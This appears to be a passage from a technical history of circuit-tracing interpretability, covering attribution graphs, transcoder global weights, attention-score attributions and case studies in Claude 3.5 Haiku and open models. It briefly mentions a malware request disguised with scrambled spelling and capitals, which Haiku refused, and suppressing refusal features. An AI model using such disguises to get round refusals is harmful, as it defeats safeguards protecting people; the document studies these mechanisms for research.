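Fixing the attention patterns makes it possible to calculate w even when s and t are at different positions, many layers apart. Whatever s writes into the stream can take many routes to t. At each layer it either stays where it is, unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the fraction of attention the head pays to that position. A route is a chain of such steps, and its effect is the product of their matrices. Adding the products for all routes from layer ℓ at the position of s to the layer and position of t gives one matrix, J_ℓ. The weight is then

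w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ · J_ℓ e_t,

where d_s^ℓ is the decoder vector that s has for layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum covers the layers from that of s up to the one just before t.

Suppose S is active on an earlier word with activation 5, and two heads carry its output to the position of T. The first head's attention to the earlier word is 0.5, and the connection through its OV matrix has strength 0.8. The second head's attention to that word is 0.1, and its connection has strength 2.0. The weight from S to T is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.6, and the edge is 5 × 0.6 = 3.0.

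The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. As with the transcoders of 2024, the feature reads a sum of everything written so far. With attention fixed, each head's output is itself a linear function of what earlier components wrote, so one can keep substituting until only embeddings, features and errors are left. The input to t is then

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t).

If T receives 3.0 from S, 1.2 from a token's embedding, −0.7 from another feature and 0.5 from an error node, its input is 4.0. If this is above the threshold, T's activation is also 4.0. Mazur and colleagues, who adapted the method to image generators, note that the decomposition is also informative for inactive features, since their input is still a sum of contributions.

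The fixed attention patterns and the sums over paths both come from the 2021 framework. Elhage and colleagues also discussed how to generalize the framework to models with MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their approach as essentially that generalization. Deep models have too many token-to-logit paths to manage, so an attribution graph breaks them into shorter paths that start and end at features.

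Software can compute the edge weights without listing every path. It takes the encoder vector of one target and carries it backwards through the frozen model in a single pass. This gives the direction at each earlier layer and position that would raise the target's input, and the dot product of that direction with a source's decoder vector gives the weight. One pass finds all the edges into one target, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used the method with a separate transcoder for each layer and limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Attribution took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and up to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Because the pass adds up all the paths between a source and a target, an edge doesn't show which attention heads contributed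 to it.

### Reducing the graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all the paths from it to the output. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. In the example above, that sum is 5.4, so S accounts for 56% of the input to T, the embedding for 22%, the suppressing feature for 13% and the error node for 9%.

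The strength of a longer path is the product of these shares. If T accounts for 20% of the input to a logit, the path from S through T has strength 0.56 × 0.20, or about 0.11. With the shares in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, the software keeps the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers acknowledge that these cut-offs are arbitrary. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a node that strongly suppresses the answer ranks as highly as one that strongly supports it.

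For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", they compared several cut-offs:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from identified sources, with removed nodes counted as errors. The replacement score is stricter. It measures the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For one example prompt, the researchers compared default-pruned graphs made with the two kinds of transcoder, both with 10 million features in total. The completeness scores were close, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for separate transcoders. The replacement scores were further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37, and even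 with the CLT, 39% of the influence on the output could not be traced back to the prompt. Small gaps evidently add up along a path, and the CLT's shorter paths are less affected.

Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes for researchers to trace a response. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell where the refusal came from.

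A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group nodes with similar roles into what they call supernodes. They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The resulting diagram reflects many human decisions about which differences to ignore. Grouping also makes up for features that are too narrow. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The label "say 'during'" therefore refers to a collection of features, each active in only some of those contexts.

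### A graph for an invented acronym

One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym from the words. The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, so the completion is a single token, "dag".

The main paths start at the last three words of the name. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. All three have positive edges to the same later features, because all that matters here is that the word begins with D. The researchers grouped these three features as "Digital", and did the same for "Analytics" and "Group".

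Attention heads carry information from these words to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote a letter in a particular position. The "Digital" features activate features for D as the first remaining letter, and "Analytics" activates a feature for A as the second. These activate features that promote continuations beginning with "DA", and then features that promote "DAG". "Group" supplies the final G. The features for "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are all in layer 13 or later.

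Each word is also connected to the "dag" logit by a direct edge, which passes through attention heads without activating any feature. Other features activate on text inside an acronym, or inside one that already begins with N, and also raise the logit. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method does not explain.

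The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They multiplied the activations of one group of features by −1, ran the model with its attention patterns held fixed, and measured the effect on the other groups and the logit. Suppressing the features for each word reduced the corresponding letter features. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced the "say DA_" features, as expected if those features combine the two letters.

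Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at this strength barely changed the "dag" logit. The researchers attributed this partly to group size, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. When they multiplied the activation of "say _A" by −5 instead, the logit did change.

These tests are weaker than they look. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding its change separately at each one could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, the researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, and hold them fixed throughout the range. Within that range, a direct edge in the graph is almost certain to pass the test because the graph and the experiment use the same decoder and encoder vectors. Suppressing "Digital", for example, almost automatically reduces "say D_". The informative results concern later steps, such as whether the change affects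 the output. The researchers also picked, for each group, the range of layers that reduced the logit most, which favors the graph.

The researchers used negative multiples because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when the features are off. The acronym experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the graph's broad layout, in which letters come from separate words and then combine, than for the size of any particular edge.

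The graph for the same model's completion of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is simpler. One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other leads from the name to features about basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group of features, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

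### Recalling a capital in two steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their case studies from those prompts. They present the case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but don't claim to know how common the mechanisms are.

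One prompt reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other was a more direct route, through a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers chose their groups of features before running any interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

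The most convincing test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find features for California. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Neither California nor Sacramento appears in that prompt, so the result is hard to explain unless the model uses a representation of the state to select the capital. Similar swaps worked for other places, but the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

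The 2021 method could not have found the Texas step, because it described a model's operations with tables whose rows and columns were tokens, and "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Haiku, it appears as a group of features in the middle of the network. Those features were extracted from MLP layers, which the 2021 models didn't have.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, they expected Haiku to improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

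In the graph for "rabbit", by contrast, features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features then contributed to the choice of the last word and, through features that are active before comparisons, to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose words that led towards "habit" instead.

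To find out where this happened, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. Only the intervention at the line break affected the final word. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

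These experiments are good evidence of planning in these poems, because a change at one position altered both the last word and the words leading up to it. An explanation based only on tokens would link "rabbit" to earlier words such as "carrot" and "grab it", and leave out the choice made at the line break. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT lacked the features for them or the model doesn't always plan.

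Other models may plan less. Hanna and Ameisen tested for the same planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a word as planned only if it influenced both the later output and the words that prepare for it. On couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the larger models to produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models had prepared for it. There was more evidence of planning over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model tended to choose "an", and features for "accountant" contributed to that choice. The smallest models always chose "a". It is unclear from this study why Haiku seems to plan whole lines when these models don't, because Haiku differs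 in training as well as size and the researchers used a different kind of transcoder.

### Results on other models

Anyone can now trace circuits in a range of open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library in May 2025, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) described how the library works on models of up to 14 billion parameters and repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B. Before the swap, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%; with "Texas" suppressed and "California" activated, it gave "Sacramento" 30% and "Austin" 9%. In another experiment, suppressing features for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English. Neuronpedia later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Replicating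 Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the company Goodfire, tested the method on a behaviour that earlier work had explained. Training a CLT has also become more practical. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reported training one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and replacement scores of about 0.8 for its CLTs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images, and found that features combining visual and semantic concepts appeared only in the higher layers. Its interventions were made on the version of the model that contained the transcoders, so they are weaker evidence about the original model than the Gemma-2 and Haiku experiments.

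## March 2025: global weights, and why single prompts came first

An attribution graph is valid for one prompt, but some of the numbers used to compute it are the same for every prompt. Each edge's strength is an activation times a weight, and part of that weight comes directly from the trained parameters of the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues call these fixed connections global weights. They tried to read them independently of any prompt, much as the same team had read attention-only models in 2021.

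### Virtual weights in a cross-layer transcoder

An edge in an attribution graph combines what a source feature s contributes to a target t directly through the residual stream with what attention heads carry from s to t. Only the direct route has a strength that is the same on every prompt, apart from the activation of s. A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the virtual weight is the dot product of the target's encoder with the sum of the source's decoders in between:

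V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ) · e_t,

where ℓ runs from the layer of s to the one just before t. This is the edge weight of an attribution graph without any of the paths through attention heads.

Suppose S is in layer 3 and T is in layer 6. S's decoders for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 with T's encoder, which sum to a virtual weight of 0.8. S also writes to layers 6 and later, but those outputs enter the stream after T has read it.

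Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature they labelled "say a game name", in layer 13 of their 18-layer model. *Circuit Tracing* lists the 20 earlier features and 20 later features with the largest connections to it. Two of the later features also promote the names of games, but others concern peptides, oil refinement, electric cars and calendar dates. The researchers labelled nine of the earlier features "unclear", and none of the other 11 had an obvious link to games.

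The same thing happened with connections to the logits. One feature clearly promotes "15", but the tokens it promotes most also include "gag", "duty" and "temper". The researchers believe this does the model little harm, because when the feature is active, "duty" is such an unlikely continuation that raising its logit hardly changes what the model writes.

To see how common such connections are, the team sampled 1,000 features from its addition graphs, spread evenly over the layers, and calculated all their virtual weights. It then checked which pairs of features were ever active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of text. Many pairs never were, including a significant proportion of those joined by positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile.

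Ameisen and colleagues said this suggested interference. But the sample might have missed the tokens on which some pairs interact, and a strong negative weight might keep two features from being active together. In 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* acknowledged that the team had identified these weights as interference "without further evidence".

### Using activations to filter the weights

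Ameisen and colleagues had two remedies, both of which require running the model. One is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain, as they did for addition. The other is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that measures how often and how strongly its two features are active together.

The simplest such score is the expected residual attribution, or ERA, the average contribution that Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed. ERA counts every token on which the target is active equally, whether it is strongly or barely active. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the team introduced a version that gives more weight to strong ones. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

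TWERA(s→t) = (E[a(t) · a(s)] / E[a(t)]) × V(s→t).

The fraction is the average activation of the source, with each token weighted by the activation of the target. Suppose that on 2% of tokens S has activation 5 and T has activation 4. On another 8% of tokens T has activation 1 and S is inactive. Then E[a(t) · a(s)] is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and E[a(t)] is 0.02 × 4 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.16. The fraction is 2.5, and with a virtual weight of 0.8 the TWERA is 2.0. If every token on which T is active counted equally, the average activation of S would be 1, for a score of 0.8. The TWERA is higher because S is active on the tokens where T is most active.

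Sorting by TWERA greatly improved the list for the game feature. All of the top 20 later features concerned games, including Texas Hold'em, sudoku, billiards and ultimate frisbee. Among the earlier features, 12 of 20 had a plausible connection to games, such as features for board games, explanations of rules and the word "play". The other eight responded to capitalized tokens, a comma, or common words such as "of" and "in".

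TWERA still includes the virtual weight as a factor, so any connection with zero weight has a TWERA of zero. The researchers concluded that the weights already contained useful information, but interference obscured it.

However, many extremely small virtual weights also received high scores. A weight of 0.08 gets the same TWERA as a weight of 0.8 if its source is ten times as active. This may be why common words rank so high for the game feature, which may well be active on the "of" in "a game of". Ameisen and colleagues considered this a flaw, because the score does much more than remove large interference weights. A very active source can contribute a lot through a small weight, so the high scores aren't exactly wrong, but they make the list closer to an average over many attribution graphs than to a reading of the weights. Like ERA, TWERA leaves out connections through attention.

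TWERA also shares ERA's weakness with inhibition, since it gives a score of zero to connections through which one feature always keeps another inactive. Ameisen and colleagues saw this as the global version of a problem with single-prompt graphs, which by default omit suppressed features. The unfiltered weights include these connections, but one can't distinguish useful negative weights from interference by looking at the weights alone.

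### The graph for 36 + 59

Addition is the best case for comparing the two approaches, because Ameisen and colleagues applied both to the same features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. They added "calc:" because the smaller 18-layer model does much better with it. Haiku correctly answers every prompt of this form with two numbers from 0 to 99, and the smaller model correctly answers 98.6% of them.

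There are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could run every one and record when each feature was active on the "=" sign. They drew the results for each feature as a 100-by-100 grid, with one number on each axis. Within this domain, the grid is a complete description of when the feature is active. Three patterns were especially important:

- "Add" features form horizontal or vertical stripes, because they depend on one of the two numbers. One is active when a number ends in 9, which the team writes as "add _9".
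- Lookup-table features form isolated points, repeated points or patches, because they require a condition on each number. The feature "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.
- Sum features form diagonals, because they depend on the total. One is active when the total ends in 5, and another when it is around 92.

In the graph for 36 + 59, features on the two numbers first separate the last digit from the approximate size. In one route, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activate the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size at different levels of precision. The least precise route includes a feature for roughly 40 plus roughly 50, and a more precise one includes a feature for roughly 36 plus roughly 60. These routes lead to a feature for totals near 92. Together, the features for totals ending in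 5 and totals near 92 activate a feature for totals ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

The lookup features are necessary because of the way a transcoder feature adds up its inputs. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, and is active if they exceed a threshold. Write h(a, b) for its total input. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4),

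since both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the total is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But if both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, and the feature would also be active on a total of 4 or 6. A general sum feature therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers. There has to be an intermediate step, and in these graphs the lookup features provide it.

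The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model while holding attention patterns fixed. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect.

With the "_6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. It kept the correct tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By that logic, suppressing "_9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warned against reading much into the exact answers. These experiments are good evidence that Haiku processes the last digit and the approximate size separately, but weaker evidence about how it combines them.

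Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the very last layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that this broadly agrees with work on neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics".

### The global weights for addition

For the global view, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. They used the data only to choose the features and didn't multiply the weights by any activation statistics.

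This is a drastic reduction. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on the addition problems, which makes about 8.6 million ordered pairs. The largest transcoder for that model has 10 million features, or 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Within the smaller set, most of the connections made sense. In Haiku, the features from the graph for 36 + 59 turned out to belong to a larger pattern:

| Feature active on 36 + 59 | Connection in the graph for this prompt | Further connections in the global weights |
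|---|---|---|
| "add _9" | activates "_6 + _9" | other lookup features, such as "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9" |
| "_6 + _9" | activates features for totals ending in 5 and in 95 | features for totals ending in 15, 25 and so on |
| total ends in 5 | receives input from "_6 + _9" | other lookup features, such as "_8 + _7" |
| roughly 36 plus roughly 60 | receives input from "add ~57" | "add ~62" |

The graph for 36 + 59 shows that the "_6 + _9" feature led to 95. The global weights also connect it to features for totals ending in 15 and 25, the right answers to 6 + 9 and 16 + 9. Those features presumably stay inactive on 36 + 59 because their other inputs, which represent the size of the total, are missing. The weights show what a feature could contribute to, but which contributions matter depends on the prompt.

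The single graph, in turn, contains information that the global weights lack. The two numbers and the "=" sign are at different positions, so attention heads have to carry the digits to where the model adds them. The single graph includes those connections and the size of each contribution, while the global graph covers only the direct connections. Addition suits the global graph unusually well because most of the computation happens on the "=" sign, after the digits have arrived. It would miss far more in a task that moved information between words at every step.

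Addition is also easier than most subjects because the researchers could check their labels on every possible input in a 100-by-100 grid. When they had only ordinary text, they made many mistakes. For example, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a general "total ends in 5" feature because of the digits that followed it. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a global graph of refusals has to rely on less certain labels.

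### What feeds the "harmful request" features

Lindsey and colleagues did use global weights to study refusals in Haiku. The graph of a single refusal can show only the harm involved in that request. One of their prompts asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The researchers wanted to know what else activates the features for harmful requests in general.

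The researchers started from a general "harmful request" feature and traced back along its high-TWERA connections. The input features often represented particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer hacking. These features were mostly active on the sort of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The general feature was active mainly in conversations where a user asked the assistant for something inappropriate. Tracing forward from it led to features for refusing.

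The researchers then used attribution graphs to test the hypothesis they had drawn from the global weights. They made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by average influence. The graphs supported the hypothesis, since several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

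The two sources of evidence aren't fully independent. TWERA gives more weight to features that are active together, and features for particular harms and for harmful requests in general would often be active on the same text anyway. Both methods also use the same transcoder. But TWERA includes the virtual weights, and the graphs for the 200 prompts show that the features contribute to actual refusals.

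Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesized that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general feature that leads to refusal. This hypothesis concerns the model's connections across many kinds of request, so no single attribution graph could have supported it.

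### Why the team concentrated on single prompts

Although global weights could reveal a lot, the team put most of its effort into graphs of single prompts. Its clearest explanations came later. In July 2025, Olah and colleagues wrote that avoiding interference weights had been "our primary motivation for studying attribution graphs". In the 2026 note on a tiny language model, the team called it "the original reason" for studying individual prompts instead of global weights.

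These are first-hand accounts. Nicholas Turner, for example, was a core contributor to *Circuit Tracing* and an author of both later notes. But both notes are about interference weights, and people may give more importance to a reason when they are writing about it. The July 2025 note also uses slightly weaker wording elsewhere, describing the graphs as "significantly designed" to avoid interference.

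The team's writing at the time is consistent with this account but less explicit. *Circuit Tracing* calls interference the "one major problem" with interpreting virtual weights, and says that unfiltered global weights are often harder to interpret than attribution graphs because of it. It does not say that avoiding interference was the main reason for tracing prompts. The concern predated the graphs. Olah had included interference weights among his five hurdles in July 2024, and the 2025 note credits Hoagy Cunningham with unpublished work on them at Anthropic in early 2024.

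Ameisen and colleagues gave a second reason why global circuits were hard to understand. Many connections pass through attention heads. In the acronym graph, for example, the features for "Digital" and for the letter D are active at different positions, so the virtual weight between them is irrelevant to how one activates the other. One could calculate a separate weight for every attention head, somewhat as the curve detectors of 2020 had a separate weight for each relative position in the image. But this would not explain when each head attends where, and it would miss connections that pass through several heads in turn. Tracing a single prompt avoids the difficulty by fixing the attention patterns.

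The paper presented attention as an obstacle to global analysis but did not give it as a reason for choosing single prompts. This obstacle probably made single prompts more attractive, however. Even without interference, the global weights would have covered only direct connections within one position, and most of the case studies in Haiku depended on moving information between words.

The number of possible connections between features probably mattered too. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, which make 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Fewer than half of these pairs can have a connection, because a feature can only affect later layers. Storing a two-byte number for each possible connection would still take up to about 900 terabytes. Keeping only one connection in a million could leave as many as 450 million. But the graph of a single prompt involves only the features active on that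 prompt.

Examining the weights of one chosen feature is practical even in a large model, because it takes only one dot product for each possible partner. Deciding which weights matter across the whole model is harder. Olah and colleagues raised this problem in July 2025 but did not give it as a reason for choosing attribution graphs.

The team still used global weights in March 2025. Lindsey and colleagues called access to them "a major advantage" of cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing* included them among the eight main elements of its method. In both papers, though, the global analyses that worked began with data. The researchers selected the features for addition using 10,000 sums, and found the inputs to the "harmful request" features using TWERA.

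## 2025: attention patterns left unexplained, then traced through pairs of features

Neither global weights nor attribution graphs explained why an attention head attends to one word and not another. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so an edge between two positions shows what information moved, but not which heads moved it or why they attended to that position.

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this mattered little, but they found many other prompts for which it made the graph essentially useless. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features on the earlier "Sally" connect directly to features that promote "Sally" and to its logit. This shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", which is obvious from the prompt. The 2021 analysis of two-layer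 models explained the more important step, in which an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues conceded that this case "might even be seen as a kind of regression".

The mechanism is harder to guess in their other example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but not to anything that picks out 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three features that are active on the correct option in such questions, and interventions confirmed that these features matter. They guessed that the model copies "B" onto the tokens of "1945", marks that option as correct, and later attends to the mark. But the model might instead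 attach a shared tag to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend straight to the letter. The graph is consistent with both explanations because its attention patterns were frozen.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues published a remedy in July 2025. Before softmax, a head's score for a query position q and a key position k is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each stream as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

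score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i(q) · a_j(k) · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with a bias or an error.

Here a_i(q) is the activation of feature i at the query position, a_j(k) is the activation of feature j at the key position, and v_i and v_j are their directions. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. Each term multiplies two activations by a number that comes from the weights. An edge in an attribution graph is calculated similarly, but with only one activation.

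Suppose two features are active on the second "Aunt": one for the word itself, with activation 2, and one for contexts in which a name should follow, with activation 3. On "Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles has activation 4 and a feature for first names has activation 1. With invented weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 for the four pairs, the terms are:

| | Key: name of an aunt or uncle | Key: first name |
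|---|---|---|
| Query: "Aunt" | 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 2 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.4 |
| Query: a name should follow | 3 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 3 × 1 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

The score is 6.0. If the only competing position has a score of 3.0, "Sally" receives 95% of the attention. Without the feature for aunts and uncles, the score would fall to 0.8 and the share to 10%.

The number of terms grows with the product of the feature counts at the two positions. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms for pairs of features. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, so one head has about 2 million terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine only the heads and positions that matter for a particular edge.

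Ge and colleagues split attention scores the same way in 2024. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find the relevant heads.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

If two transcoder features are many layers apart, information can travel between them through any chain of heads in the intervening layers. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, as it did in the path expansions of 2021. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Several heads may still contribute to an edge in parallel, but no edge contains a chain of heads.

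The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a simple sum over the heads of one layer:

Σ_h a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W^h_OV v_s) · A^h.

A^h is the fraction of head h's attention at the target's position that goes to the source's position. Each term is a "head loading", one head's share of the edge. A researcher explains an edge by reading the QK attributions of the heads with the largest loadings.

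This fix replaces transcoders with autoencoders, so connections through MLP layers are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that these connections may be uninterpretable or hold only near the prompt being studied, a problem the transcoders of 2024 had solved. The team also tried two ways of keeping transcoders and adding features for attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

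### What the new graphs explained

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested this by changing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only where those heads compute attention scores. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

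The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

Information about "Aunt" reaches "Sally" through other heads, which match a query feature for first names with a key feature for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". In 2021, the corresponding head seemed to attend mainly by position. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, so it is unclear how much it contributes here. Position would presumably matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

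A longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", showed two kinds of match with little interaction between them. Features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. In a table like the one above, the large entries would lie on the diagonal, so no single pair of directions could account for the score.

Haiku also completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the team had guessed that special heads reverse meanings. The new analysis traced those edges to a limited set of heads, whose attention scores depend on query features for opposites and key features for adjectives. Suppressing the features for opposites made the model repeat "petit" or give synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*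 (2025) reports a similar result for an English prompt in a model trained to attend to few positions. Five combinations of head and positions in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small". In that model, though, features for opposites acted mainly on the keys.

The most surprising result came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. The researchers call them concordance and discordance heads. They had expected Haiku to work out the banana's color and compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads' queries shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23"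 from "18+6=23", again without any clear sign that the model had calculated the sum first.

These are single prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only these roles elsewhere. QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but the attention it receives also depends on the scores of competing tokens. The method can calculate those too, but researchers have to search them by hand for anything that steered attention away. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which adds an influence that features in the residual stream don't represent.

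### Multiple choice beyond one question

For the World War II question, the team's original guess was largely right. The heads that carry "B" match "correct answer" features on the key side with query-side features for needing to answer a multiple-choice question. They also attend more weakly to correct answers in any context, through the query-side bias. The researchers confirmed the role of the "correct answer" features by suppressing them on option B and injecting them into A or C. But error nodes hid most of how the model decides that 1945 is correct.

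Anthropic's November 2025 update extended the analysis to 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent preceded each question. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so Haiku apparently identified the right answer but often failed to select it.

The researchers traced this failure to another pair of features. A query feature for refusing and redirecting a request interacts negatively with key features for harmful content. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs in the same head. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. The explanation is incomplete because suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%.

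A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, raises an objection to the general account. If the options come before the question, a model can't mark the correct one as it reads them, because it hasn't seen the question yet. Yet in three tests on Llama models that did well with either order, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both cases. The post did not test Haiku, and the same heads could use different features for the two orders. The interventions on Haiku are therefore still good evidence for prompts where the question comes first, but "correct answer" features can't fully explain what such heads do.

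### One function spread over several heads

QK attributions describe one head at a time, which may be the wrong unit. In attention superposition, a model spreads one attentional function over several heads, each of which also takes part in other functions. Anthropic's researchers had suspected since their May 2023 update that models do this.

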